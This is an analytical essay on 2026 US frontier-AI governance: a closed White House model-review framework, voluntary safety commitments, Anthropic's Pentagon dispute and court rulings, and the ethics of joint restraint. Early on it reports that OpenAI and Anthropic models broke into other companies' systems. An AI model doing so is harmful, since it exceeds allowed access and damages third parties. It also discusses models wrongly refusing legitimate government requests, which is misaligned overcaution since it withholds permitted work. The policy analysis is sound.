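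The government was reviewing models case by case. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes how it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they returned. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and on July 21 Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Within about two months, three competitors had all submitted to some form of review. The companies could hardly argue that the risk was hypothetical after OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models.

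### The August framework

A White House official said the AI framework was complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

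Much of what outsiders know about the rulebook comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Models with downloadable weights appear to be exempt. Developers are to submit versions that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the government's rules would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and limit employees' access. Nolan took this to mean that a company might have to restrict its own use of a new model while officials examined it. That would be a significant development norm, because companies often use models internally long before release, and many earlier proposals for oversight did not address this.

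Accounts differ on how firmly the companies committed. Nolan wrote that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology noted that the White House had announced no agreement and that no participant had publicly described one. The companies have probably accepted the process in practice without making a promise that outsiders could hold them to.

Before the meeting, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent the White House joint comments, according to a Politico report cited by Campus Technology. Joint comments from rivals are better evidence of shared expectations than separate signatures on the same form. This is also the best-documented case of the three companies acting together, but it was less impressive as a safety measure because it narrowed the government's role. The companies asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, during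 development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

The companies may also have had little choice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had in effect created an involuntary system of preapproval, and cited the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". According to Just Security, the administration called it voluntary because it could not have imposed a licensing scheme without authority from Congress. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that in August AI companies were also pitching safety ideas to keep their federal contracts.

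Supporters of the common-buyer argument see this pressure as the way the method is supposed to work. But it makes the result more fragile, since companies that comply out of fear of the government may stop when its priorities change. Military purchasing also deserves less credit for the testing than the argument requires. Although security agencies have since taken over much of the process, Anthropic and OpenAI first opened their models to testing for a civilian agency in 2024, before the Pentagon awarded any of the four contracts.

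### The September commitments and their deadlines

In late September, after a meeting with Trump, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a public "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They agreed to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems, submit to outside audits, and have an independent board committee review progress. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the developers were "moving together as one". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

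These are development norms in the full sense because they apply to a model whoever uses it. The security side of government now oversees them. The White House task force responsible, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told developers to report incidents in which their models go wrong (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Emil Michael, who pressed the companies to drop their use limits, is one of its vice chairs and now helps supervise their safety controls.

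On December 3 the White House published dates for the promises. By December 31, 2026, each of the six companies is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held its first board review. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so all six could meet the deadline with quite different rules. Still, if one of them has no auditor in January, the other five and the public will be able to notice, which they could not do under the secret framework.

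### Whether a classified rulebook can become a norm

People who otherwise disagree about regulation have objected to the secrecy of the August framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that a hidden evaluation does not help outsiders tell a fault in a model from a mistake in how someone implemented it. In June, officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

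Defenders of the framework have a reasonable case for keeping the details of its tests private. Campus Technology acknowledged that a detailed benchmark for hacking ability would show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own tools. A norm among developers also requires only that they know the rule and expect each other to keep it. They can know the rule without published tests, just as driving test candidates know what they must be able to do even though examiners do not publish the route in advance.

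That answer does not work for the rest of the framework, because the White House has withheld the capability requirements for candidates. Smaller developers do not know whether the rules cover them. Even the participating companies cannot be sure which models count if nobody has clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Such a company can obey a decision about its own model but cannot easily judge whether a rival is complying.

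The government could fix much of this without revealing any tests. On August 3 five Democratic senators asked for a public framework and an unclassified explanation of it, with a classified annex if necessary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made a more detailed proposal. It argued that because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It suggested that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and officials with clearances would still make the final decision.

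The White House had not released its framework for testing AI models by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. Secret tests can support a public norm, but too little is known about the framework's rules for them to be a norm yet.

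### Norms through refusal

Anthropic's defenders believe a company can also set norms by refusing some military work. "We Will Not Be Divided," a letter from Google and OpenAI employees, takes roughly this view. In this view, a company shows that it is serious about a limit when it gives up a valuable contract over it. The refusal is also public, while the terms other companies negotiate are mostly secret, so everyone in the industry learns what at least one competitor will not do.

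Some of what followed fits this account. Altman endorsed Anthropic's red lines the same evening, and OpenAI's March amendment addressed purchased data, a concern Amodei had raised. It is hard to say how much of this the refusal caused, because OpenAI was also responding to public criticism of its own contract. The amendment may have depended both on Anthropic making purchased data an issue and on OpenAI still being able to negotiate over it.

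Refusal did less to change the Pentagon's behaviour. Michael had already described Anthropic as the only holdout among the four, and the department quickly signed with OpenAI instead. A company that refuses alone can show its competitors where they might draw a line, but the customer can buy from them unless they refuse too.

Anthropic also kept cooperating with the government on safety after refusing the Pentagon's terms. It joined OpenAI and Google in commenting on the draft framework, attended the August meeting and signed the September commitments while the Pentagon still classed it as a supply-chain risk. Rivals made common promises about how they build and check their models even though they could not agree on what the military may do with them.

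## The case against setting norms through military cooperation

Critics of the idea fall into two camps that want opposite things. One holds that elected governments should decide what the military does with AI, and that suppliers should not add limits of their own. The other holds that military work lowers the companies' standards, and some in this camp want companies to refuse it altogether. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop both of its use limits, while the director of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 civil society groups, called them "a bare minimum of responsible conduct", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

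### Elected governments and unelected suppliers

When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he wrote that the decision on how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth added that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The serious argument behind the insults is that a private company in effect makes defence policy if its contract stops a commander from doing something that Congress has left lawful. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut a budget, but neither can vote Dario Amodei out of Anthropic.

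Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a narrower version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the military depends on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

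Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company saw its limits as standing conditions of sale, but the Pentagon saw them as a veto, partly because, it claimed, officials would have to call Anthropic for an exception.

Some people who distrust the Pentagon also dislike leaving such decisions to companies. Shoker wrote that democracy "can't survive on the goodwill of CEOs" and that the public does not have to accept whatever ethical threshold a private firm sets on matters of life and death.

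The argument is weaker as a defence of the current arrangements, because elected legislators have set few of the limits. The Pentagon has mostly set its own, through contracts and a directive that it can rewrite. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observed that negotiators were settling the most consequential questions about AI in contracts, while legislatures and international forums were not settling them. The Pentagon's internal oversight was also thin. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, that the department had filled only three of its ten authorised "Responsible AI" posts as of February 2026. Its working council on the subject did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

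### The June memorandum on suppliers

Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 turned the democratic argument into policy. It forbids suppliers to block or disable a system that missions depend on, and it lets the government end contracts with those that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted this as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic. The wording is so broad that a company that asked for the same limit in every negotiation could arguably show such a pattern without ever breaking a contract.

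The memorandum also bans using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens. The ban does not address Anthropic's complaint, which was about lawful surveillance.

Klare also noted that the memorandum requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI across the national security agencies. The administration is therefore willing to impose safety requirements as long as it writes them, which helps explain why cooperation through the government has gone further on testing than on use limits.

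### The California ruling

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes with different definitions, and the two courts reached opposite results.

The older statute, Section 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic did not fit that definition and set the designation aside. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond.

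The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael. By the time of the ruling, its lawyers had backed away from the memo's central claim, that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust Anthropic, and Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism. The government also had not acted as if it feared sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, with Amodei, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

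Lin had signalled this view in March, in a preliminary order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government makes an American company a potential saboteur.

Under the August ruling, a company that insists on limits can lose its contract but is protected from further punishment. The ruling did not give Anthropic a right to sell Claude on its own terms, and Lin stated that the department is free to choose its AI supplier.

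### The appeals ruling and the dissent

The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

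On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The 2018 definition covers "any person", not only an adversary. It refers to the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority reasoned roughly as follows:

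1. To "manipulate" a product means only to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function means only to decline to grant it. Neither word requires a bad motive, so the test is what Anthropic does, whatever its reasons.
2. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do by training it. It may have no remote "kill switch", but the Pentagon will need new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic trains each of those versions too.
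3. Hegseth could therefore make "a clean break" and did not have to study every contractor's use of Claude in search of a milder remedy.

The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. It also held that any failure to give advance notice did no harm, since Anthropic had been able to respond later and had failed to change Hegseth's mind. The opinion made a version of the democratic argument, saying that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

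Because "manipulate" appears in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, Henderson concluded that the statute covers subversive acts "carried out through deceptive means". But Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. Henderson warned that any company that replaced it would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Courthouse News reported that she had called the decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

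Her reading seems to fit the purpose of a supply-chain security law better. The majority's definition could describe every AI developer, since all of them use training to control what their models do. At the hearing, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out that the same is true of rivals' models. The government's lawyer cited trust and the "very real prospect of new red lines" as what set Anthropic apart.

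OpenAI might fit the majority's definition even better than Anthropic did. It says its safety stack can block requests, while the monitoring tool on the government version of Claude could not. There is no sign that the Pentagon plans to designate OpenAI, but the ruling gives it a strong threat if OpenAI ever blocks a lawful request. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warned that the statute had become a potentially coercive procurement tool.

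### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. It also cites Hegseth's attacks on its "ideology" as evidence of retaliation, which the majority had not found.

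Anthropic has broad support. Fifteen outside briefs to the panel backed it, including one from OpenAI and Google employees. Only Thayer's backed the government. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have since urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

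The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands, even though Lin has set the other designation aside.

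### Outdated law and the right to decline a sale

Anthropic replies to the democratic argument on surveillance that lawmakers never considered the practice they have supposedly permitted. An agency could always buy millions of records, but it did not have enough analysts to study millions of people, and that shortage protected privacy even where the law did not. AI removes this protection without a vote in Congress.

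Whether a use is lawful also depends on who interprets the law, so a company that accepts "all lawful purposes" accepts the executive branch's interpretation too. Shoker recalled the memos in which George W. Bush administration lawyers justified torture, and the Obama administration's practice of leaving certain civilians out of its count of people killed by drones.

These are good reasons to change the law, but they are less convincing as reasons for Anthropic to fill the gap. Congress has known for years that agencies buy personal data and could have prohibited it. It may have left the practice legal through neglect, but it may also have chosen to.

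A simpler reply is that a seller may decline a sale. Chatham House noted that restrictions on how customers use a technology are extremely common, and that a buyer who dislikes them can find another supplier. The Pentagon found one within hours, and Amodei had offered several times to help the department move from Claude to another vendor. Even Thayer accepts that a company may turn the government down, so the disagreement is about companies whose products the military already depends on, and about how far the government may go in response. Hegseth responded by declaring that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Chatham House called this a potential "death sentence" for any company that relies on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips.

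A company's right to decline work justifies a lone refusal better than it justifies a common norm. Anthropic's refusal did not decide national policy, because the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI. If all four developers had held to the same limits, the Pentagon could not have bought a comparable American model free of those limits, and the companies would have settled that policy among themselves. The democratic objection grows stronger as their cooperation becomes more complete.

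Even then the government would have remedies. Congress could legislate, and Hegseth had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act. After a joint refusal, elected officials would have to overrule the companies in public, and voters could then judge that decision.

### Pressure for fewer refusals

Opponents worry that military customers want models that rarely refuse requests. The contract papers that Biddle obtained refer to "minimal refusal rates", meaning that a model should decline as few requests as possible. Hegseth's January strategy also calls for models without usage constraints. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A developer that wants to keep the Pentagon's business has good reason to train its models not to refuse such requests.

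Some refusals are mistakes. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. In this case, reducing refusals improved the product and probably didn't make anyone less safe.

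A refusal rate includes both mistaken and justified refusals. Suppose a model declines 30 of every 1,000 requests, and 20 of those refusals are mistakes. A developer could correct the 20 and lower the rate from 3% to 1%. It could also remove all 30 and lower the rate to zero, which would look better on this measure, but the model would then carry out ten requests it should have declined. To tell the two kinds of refusal apart, someone has to decide what a military model should refuse, and the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on that.

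Military cooperation may weaken safety norms only for the military versions of models. Anthropic built separate models for national security users and gave them a looser policy, which by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Its commercial policy remained stricter. There is little public evidence that fewer refusals in a government model have weakened the safeguards in a civilian one, so the argument that cooperation weakens norms is much stronger for the models the military uses than for the industry's standards as a whole.

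### Secrecy and outside checks

Shoker wrote that military AI is hard to study because language models are difficult to interpret, defence and intelligence agencies keep their work secret as a matter of policy, and war zones are full of confusion and disinformation.

Secrecy also stops the companies from checking on each other. Google, for example, cannot see whether OpenAI's filters work on a classified network. Companies can hardly enforce a shared limit on military use if they would not notice when one of them broke it.

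Some checking does take place inside the secure networks. Before a new version of Claude went into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested it with prompts that imitated real tasks. They compared its answers with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic responded to their feedback but did not run or supervise the tests. This is better than having a developer test its own model, and it partly answers the objection that secrecy rules out independent checks. But the Pentagon is also the customer, and its testers may care more about whether a model completes a task than whether it should.

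### Dependence on military revenue

A company that earns money from the military may find it harder to object later. The direct payments, capped at $200 million for each of the 2025 agreements, are small for this industry, but the indirect exposure is larger. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that the designation could lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

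Much of the Pentagon's leverage therefore seems to come from private customers that also do military work. This complicates the case for staying away, because a developer with no defence contract could still lose those customers if the Pentagon designated it. Dependent developers can still refuse, however. Anthropic did so despite the threat, and Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after its employees protested.

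### How contested uses come to look normal

Taking part can also change what a company regards as acceptable. When Shoker joined OpenAI in 2021, the company prohibited all military use. In 2024 it replaced that rule with wording that Shoker thought lacked specifics. Google left Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, but eight years later it reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose". Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions before its dispute with the Pentagon over the last two.

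Vague language makes such changes easier. Shoker warned readers to be suspicious when companies say their military work is neither "offensive" nor "kinetic", and remarked that the trigger is the part of an AI weapon that has least to do with AI. Google described its Maven software as "non-offensive" in 2018 because it only detected objects, but detecting objects is part of finding targets.

The pattern is real, but military work may not have caused it. Over those years, models became far more capable, political attitudes to defence work changed, and the companies competed harder for government business. Participation probably made each step easier to accept without being the main reason for it. The dispute may also have made further steps easier to accept. During the argument over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Claude was already being used to help pick out targets in Iran,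 which neither of Anthropic's limits prohibited.

### Refusing the work altogether

Some employees want their companies to stay out of military work. In February a coalition that included the Alphabet Workers Union, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and No Tech for Apartheid told Google, Microsoft and Amazon to "reject the Pentagon's advances" and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies. These demands went well beyond "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked Google and OpenAI to keep two limits. The thousands of Google workers who protested against Maven in 2018 also objected to their company being in the business of war at all.

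The usual objection to abstaining is that it leaves the field to less careful suppliers, and events since 2018 partly support this. Maven continued without Google, and its successor now helps the military with targeting. Still, Bloomberg Government reported that Google's departure set back the Pentagon's efforts to develop military AI. A delay has some value if the technology is not ready. Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, wrote in February 2026 that relying too heavily on language models now was "a recipe for catastrophe" and that none in its current form belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

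The reply also assumes that a careful supplier can do something useful by taking part. Anthropic could influence Claude's behavior through training, but it could not see the military's prompts or technically enforce the limits in its contract. When it tried to keep those limits, the Pentagon replaced it. OpenAI has a better case for taking part if it does control its safety stack. A company that justifies taking part by saying it will be careful should be able to name some control that the next supplier would not have had.

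### What use limits leave out

Both camps can also object that an agreement on how the military uses a model is weak evidence of how safely a company built it. Anthropic's two limits were policy terms, so deleting them would not have changed Claude. The government conceded that Claude carried the same technical risks as other frontier models, although Anthropic had asked for the strictest terms. Limits on surveillance or weapons would not have prevented OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from breaking into other companies' systems in 2026. Companies can also agree on how to build models without agreeing on military use, as six of them did in September.

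The objection is weaker where a use limit depends on a model's reliability, as Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons does, because testers can measure reliability. They could also test one small part of the surveillance limit, Anthropic's fear that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user had asked for. A tester could give a model a narrow search and record what else it gathers. This test would not address Anthropic's larger objection, which is to surveillance that works as intended.

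Katsas and Rao's worry about unpredictable models is also about how companies build them. The Pentagon already tests models for unpredictability before deployment, and Lin criticised its case partly because the Pentagon never explained why those tests were not enough. A shared version of the tests would be a development norm, which the companies could adopt without settling their dispute over use.

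But disputes over use can interfere with development. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation partly because the company trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and refusal training is one of the main ways developers make any model safer. A company that reads the ruling cautiously may weaken that training in the models it sells to the government, even if it never asks for limits on their use.

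## Whether ethics justifies setting competition aside

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, it lost its place as a supplier, while the military kept access to frontier models through its rivals. The moral case for joint restraint starts from that outcome. The employees' letter "We Will Not Be Divided" relies on something like this argument:

1. Competition pushes each company to accept military uses that it thinks wrong, because a rival will take the contract if it refuses.
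2. Those uses would do grave harm.
3. The companies could prevent the harm, or much of it, by holding back together.
4. Competitors who can prevent grave harm by holding back together, at a cost they can bear, ought to do so.
5. The companies therefore ought to hold back together.

The claim about competition fits OpenAI best, since it said it shared Anthropic's red lines and then accepted weaker wording, but it fits xAI poorly, since xAI never said it objected to any lawful use. The Pentagon's threats also put pressure on companies. A company with no rivals would still have had to worry about being designated a supply-chain risk, though the government would find it harder to designate every leading developer than just one.

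The gravity of the harm depends on the use. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argued that mass surveillance is already unlawful, and that autonomous weapons would currently do so little to spare civilians that using them would probably violate international law. If that is right, a contract for any lawful use already excludes both. Amodei thought that some mass surveillance was legal, but lawful acts can also do grave harm. The larger difficulty is that both terms are broad. "Mass surveillance" might mean one search of purchased location data or a permanent file on every citizen, and "autonomous weapon" covers a ship's defence against missiles as well as a drone that hunts people in a city. The premise that the harm is grave is easy to accept for the permanent file and the drone, but much harder to accept for the ship's missile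 defence.

Joint restraint could do some good even though other suppliers and freely downloadable models would remain. Christensen points out in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* that having fewer sellers in the arms trade tends to raise prices, so the buyer may end up with fewer or less destructive weapons. Similarly, if the leading AI developers refused, the Pentagon might get a weaker surveillance tool, or get it later. This leaves open whether their incentives would let them keep refusing.

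That leaves the claim that competitors can have a duty to hold back together, which conflicts with the usual view of what competition allows.

### Why competition normally excuses self-interest

A petrol station that cuts its prices takes customers from the station across the street, and nobody expects the owner to feel guilty. Heath's *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) explains why. In a competition, each person gains by trying harder whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off than if they had all tried less. If every runner trains for three hours a day, a slower one has reason to train for four, and the faster ones must then do the same. The most talented runner still wins, but everyone has worked much harder. Society encourages this because other people benefit. Spectators see better races, and when shops compete, customers pay less and everyone can tell from prices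 what is scarce.

The permission to compete therefore depends on those outside benefits. Steroids, like training, force other runners to follow or lose, but steroids ruin the athletes' health. In Heath's business example, paprika makers in Hungary in 1994 improved the colour of their spice by adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead. Honest makers came under pressure to do the same, and officials had to remove all paprika from the country's shops. Heath concluded that a firm should not profit from market failures, such as a chance to push its costs onto outsiders, even where the law allows it.

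Heath's permission to compete applies when AI developers try to offer the Pentagon a cheaper or more reliable model for logistics, because taxpayers benefit. Competing by accepting fewer limits on surveillance is closer to the lead paint example, because the winner gets a contract while the harm falls on the people whose records the model searches.

The comparison is inexact because the Pentagon, unlike the Hungarian customers, knows what it is buying. It also acts for a government that Americans elect, so someone on the buyer's side is supposed to look after any of them under surveillance. Foreign civilians have no such representative, so by Heath's reasoning they have a stronger claim to a company's restraint than Americans do. Anthropic's limit on weapons would protect them, but its limit on surveillance covers only Americans, as Crisis Response Journal noted.

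Heath also considered what a firm should do when its rivals behave badly. It should "take the high road" and accept that it may lose. A rival's misconduct can sometimes excuse a firm that copies it, which means that the firm did wrong but deserves less blame. It cannot justify the firm, which would mean that copying was the right thing to do. A developer that drops a limit it believes in to keep the Pentagon's business can ask for an excuse at most. (Courts treat ethical excuses for agreements between rivals by rules of their own.)

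None of this automatically supports an agreement among rivals. In the film *Chariots of Fire*, which Heath discusses, British runners tacitly agree not to train very hard and put pressure on a newcomer who does. Their understanding makes life easier for them but gives spectators a worse race, much as a price cartel helps sellers and hurts customers. A pact against steroids also limits what competitors may do, but it preserves what makes the contest worthwhile. A joint refusal to build mass surveillance would resemble the steroid pact, while an agreement on what to charge the Pentagon would resemble the runners' understanding. Some agreements would resemble both. A joint refusal to supply autonomous weapons might protect civilians, but it would also save the companies the expense of making their models reliable enough for the job.

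Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* explained that Heath's theory derives the duties of business from market efficiency, not from rights or fairness. Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, objected that the theory would allow significant harms even in a perfectly competitive market. Most people who oppose mass surveillance think it violates rights, and would oppose it just as much if it were efficient. Heath's theory is therefore more useful for showing that competition is no defence than for showing what is wrong with surveillance.

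Heath admitted that competitive pressure would probably keep any corporation from meeting all of these standards soon. But one of them, not opposing new rules that would correct a market failure, requires relatively little sacrifice. A developer afraid to be the only one to refuse surveillance work could still support a law that bound its rivals too, or at least not lobby against it.

### "If we do not, someone else will"

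The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In Glover's example, a scientist is offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will take the job. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa made the same argument. Glover noticed that the defence would also cover a hired killer, since there is always another candidate. He still took it seriously because he thought that consequences decide whether an act is wrong, so an act that made no difference would not be wrong. The scientist still has to show that taking the job makes no difference.

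People often confuse a tiny difference with none. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later they come back with moral doubts. Every bowl holds 100 beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers again have no lunch. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, however small. The same reasoning applies to a company whose model only matches names across databases while other firms supply the rest of a surveillance system.

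A refusal can also have side effects. The scientist who turns the job down on principle may do something useful instead, and makes weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues. The next applicant would have done neither. Glover paid particular attention to spirals, in which the number of people doing something influences how many others do it. When people start to sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Nobody can predict which sale will start the run, or which refusal might lead others to refuse. Glover accepted that side effects would not always settle the matter, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. But a frontier developer is not obscure, and hundreds of employees at Anthropic's rivals publicly backed its limits.

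People also easily exaggerate how replaceable a supplier is. Buyers usually choose a seller for its quality or price, so Christensen argued in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) that people should presume an arms sale makes a difference until the evidence shows otherwise. The Stimson Center, in *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), similarly doubted that countries cut off from American arms can simply switch to another supplier. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and Trump allowed months for phasing it out, which suggests that the company was not fully replaceable in February. The Pentagon quickly found another contractor, but not necessarily an equally good model. If the leading models become more alike, one company's refusal will matter less.

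Some companies can make a better argument, that they will supply the military more carefully than whoever would replace them. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that people can justify their own wrong by pointing to the wrongs others would have committed only if they acted in order to prevent those wrongs. An arms dealer who acted for money cannot claim this justification afterwards. OpenAI can point to its request for common terms as some evidence of a wider purpose, though it also gained a customer.

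Christensen tested the argument on British arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. Ministers said that the sales gave Britain influence, which it used to reduce civilian deaths. Christensen replied that arming a force that fights unjustly is presumptively wrong, so the seller must show that it does more good than its likely replacement would, and enough to make up for the harm its own sales cause. It must also use the influence it gains. Christensen concluded that Britain had not met this standard, partly because it had given up the chance to join Germany, Denmark and others in stopping sales, which would have put more pressure on the remaining suppliers.

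By this standard, a developer would have to show that its safeguards had prevented misuse, which secrecy makes hard. It should also consider what was lost by not taking a joint stand with other developers, if the law would have allowed one.

An offer of joint restraint further weakens the excuse that a rival would take the contract anyway. If every capable developer is willing to refuse as long as the others do, there may be nobody left to take the work. A company that says it accepts a contract only because of its rivals should welcome such an offer. If it declines without a legal reason, its rivals were probably not the real reason it accepted the contract.

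### Taking part without making a difference

Some philosophers think that people can share responsibility for a harm that would have happened without them. Christopher Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in the Second World War. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 8,000 crew in about 1,000 aircraft killed some 35,000 civilians, and just as many would have died if only 999 aircraft had flown. Every airman could truthfully say that he had made no difference. Kutz nevertheless holds that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*).

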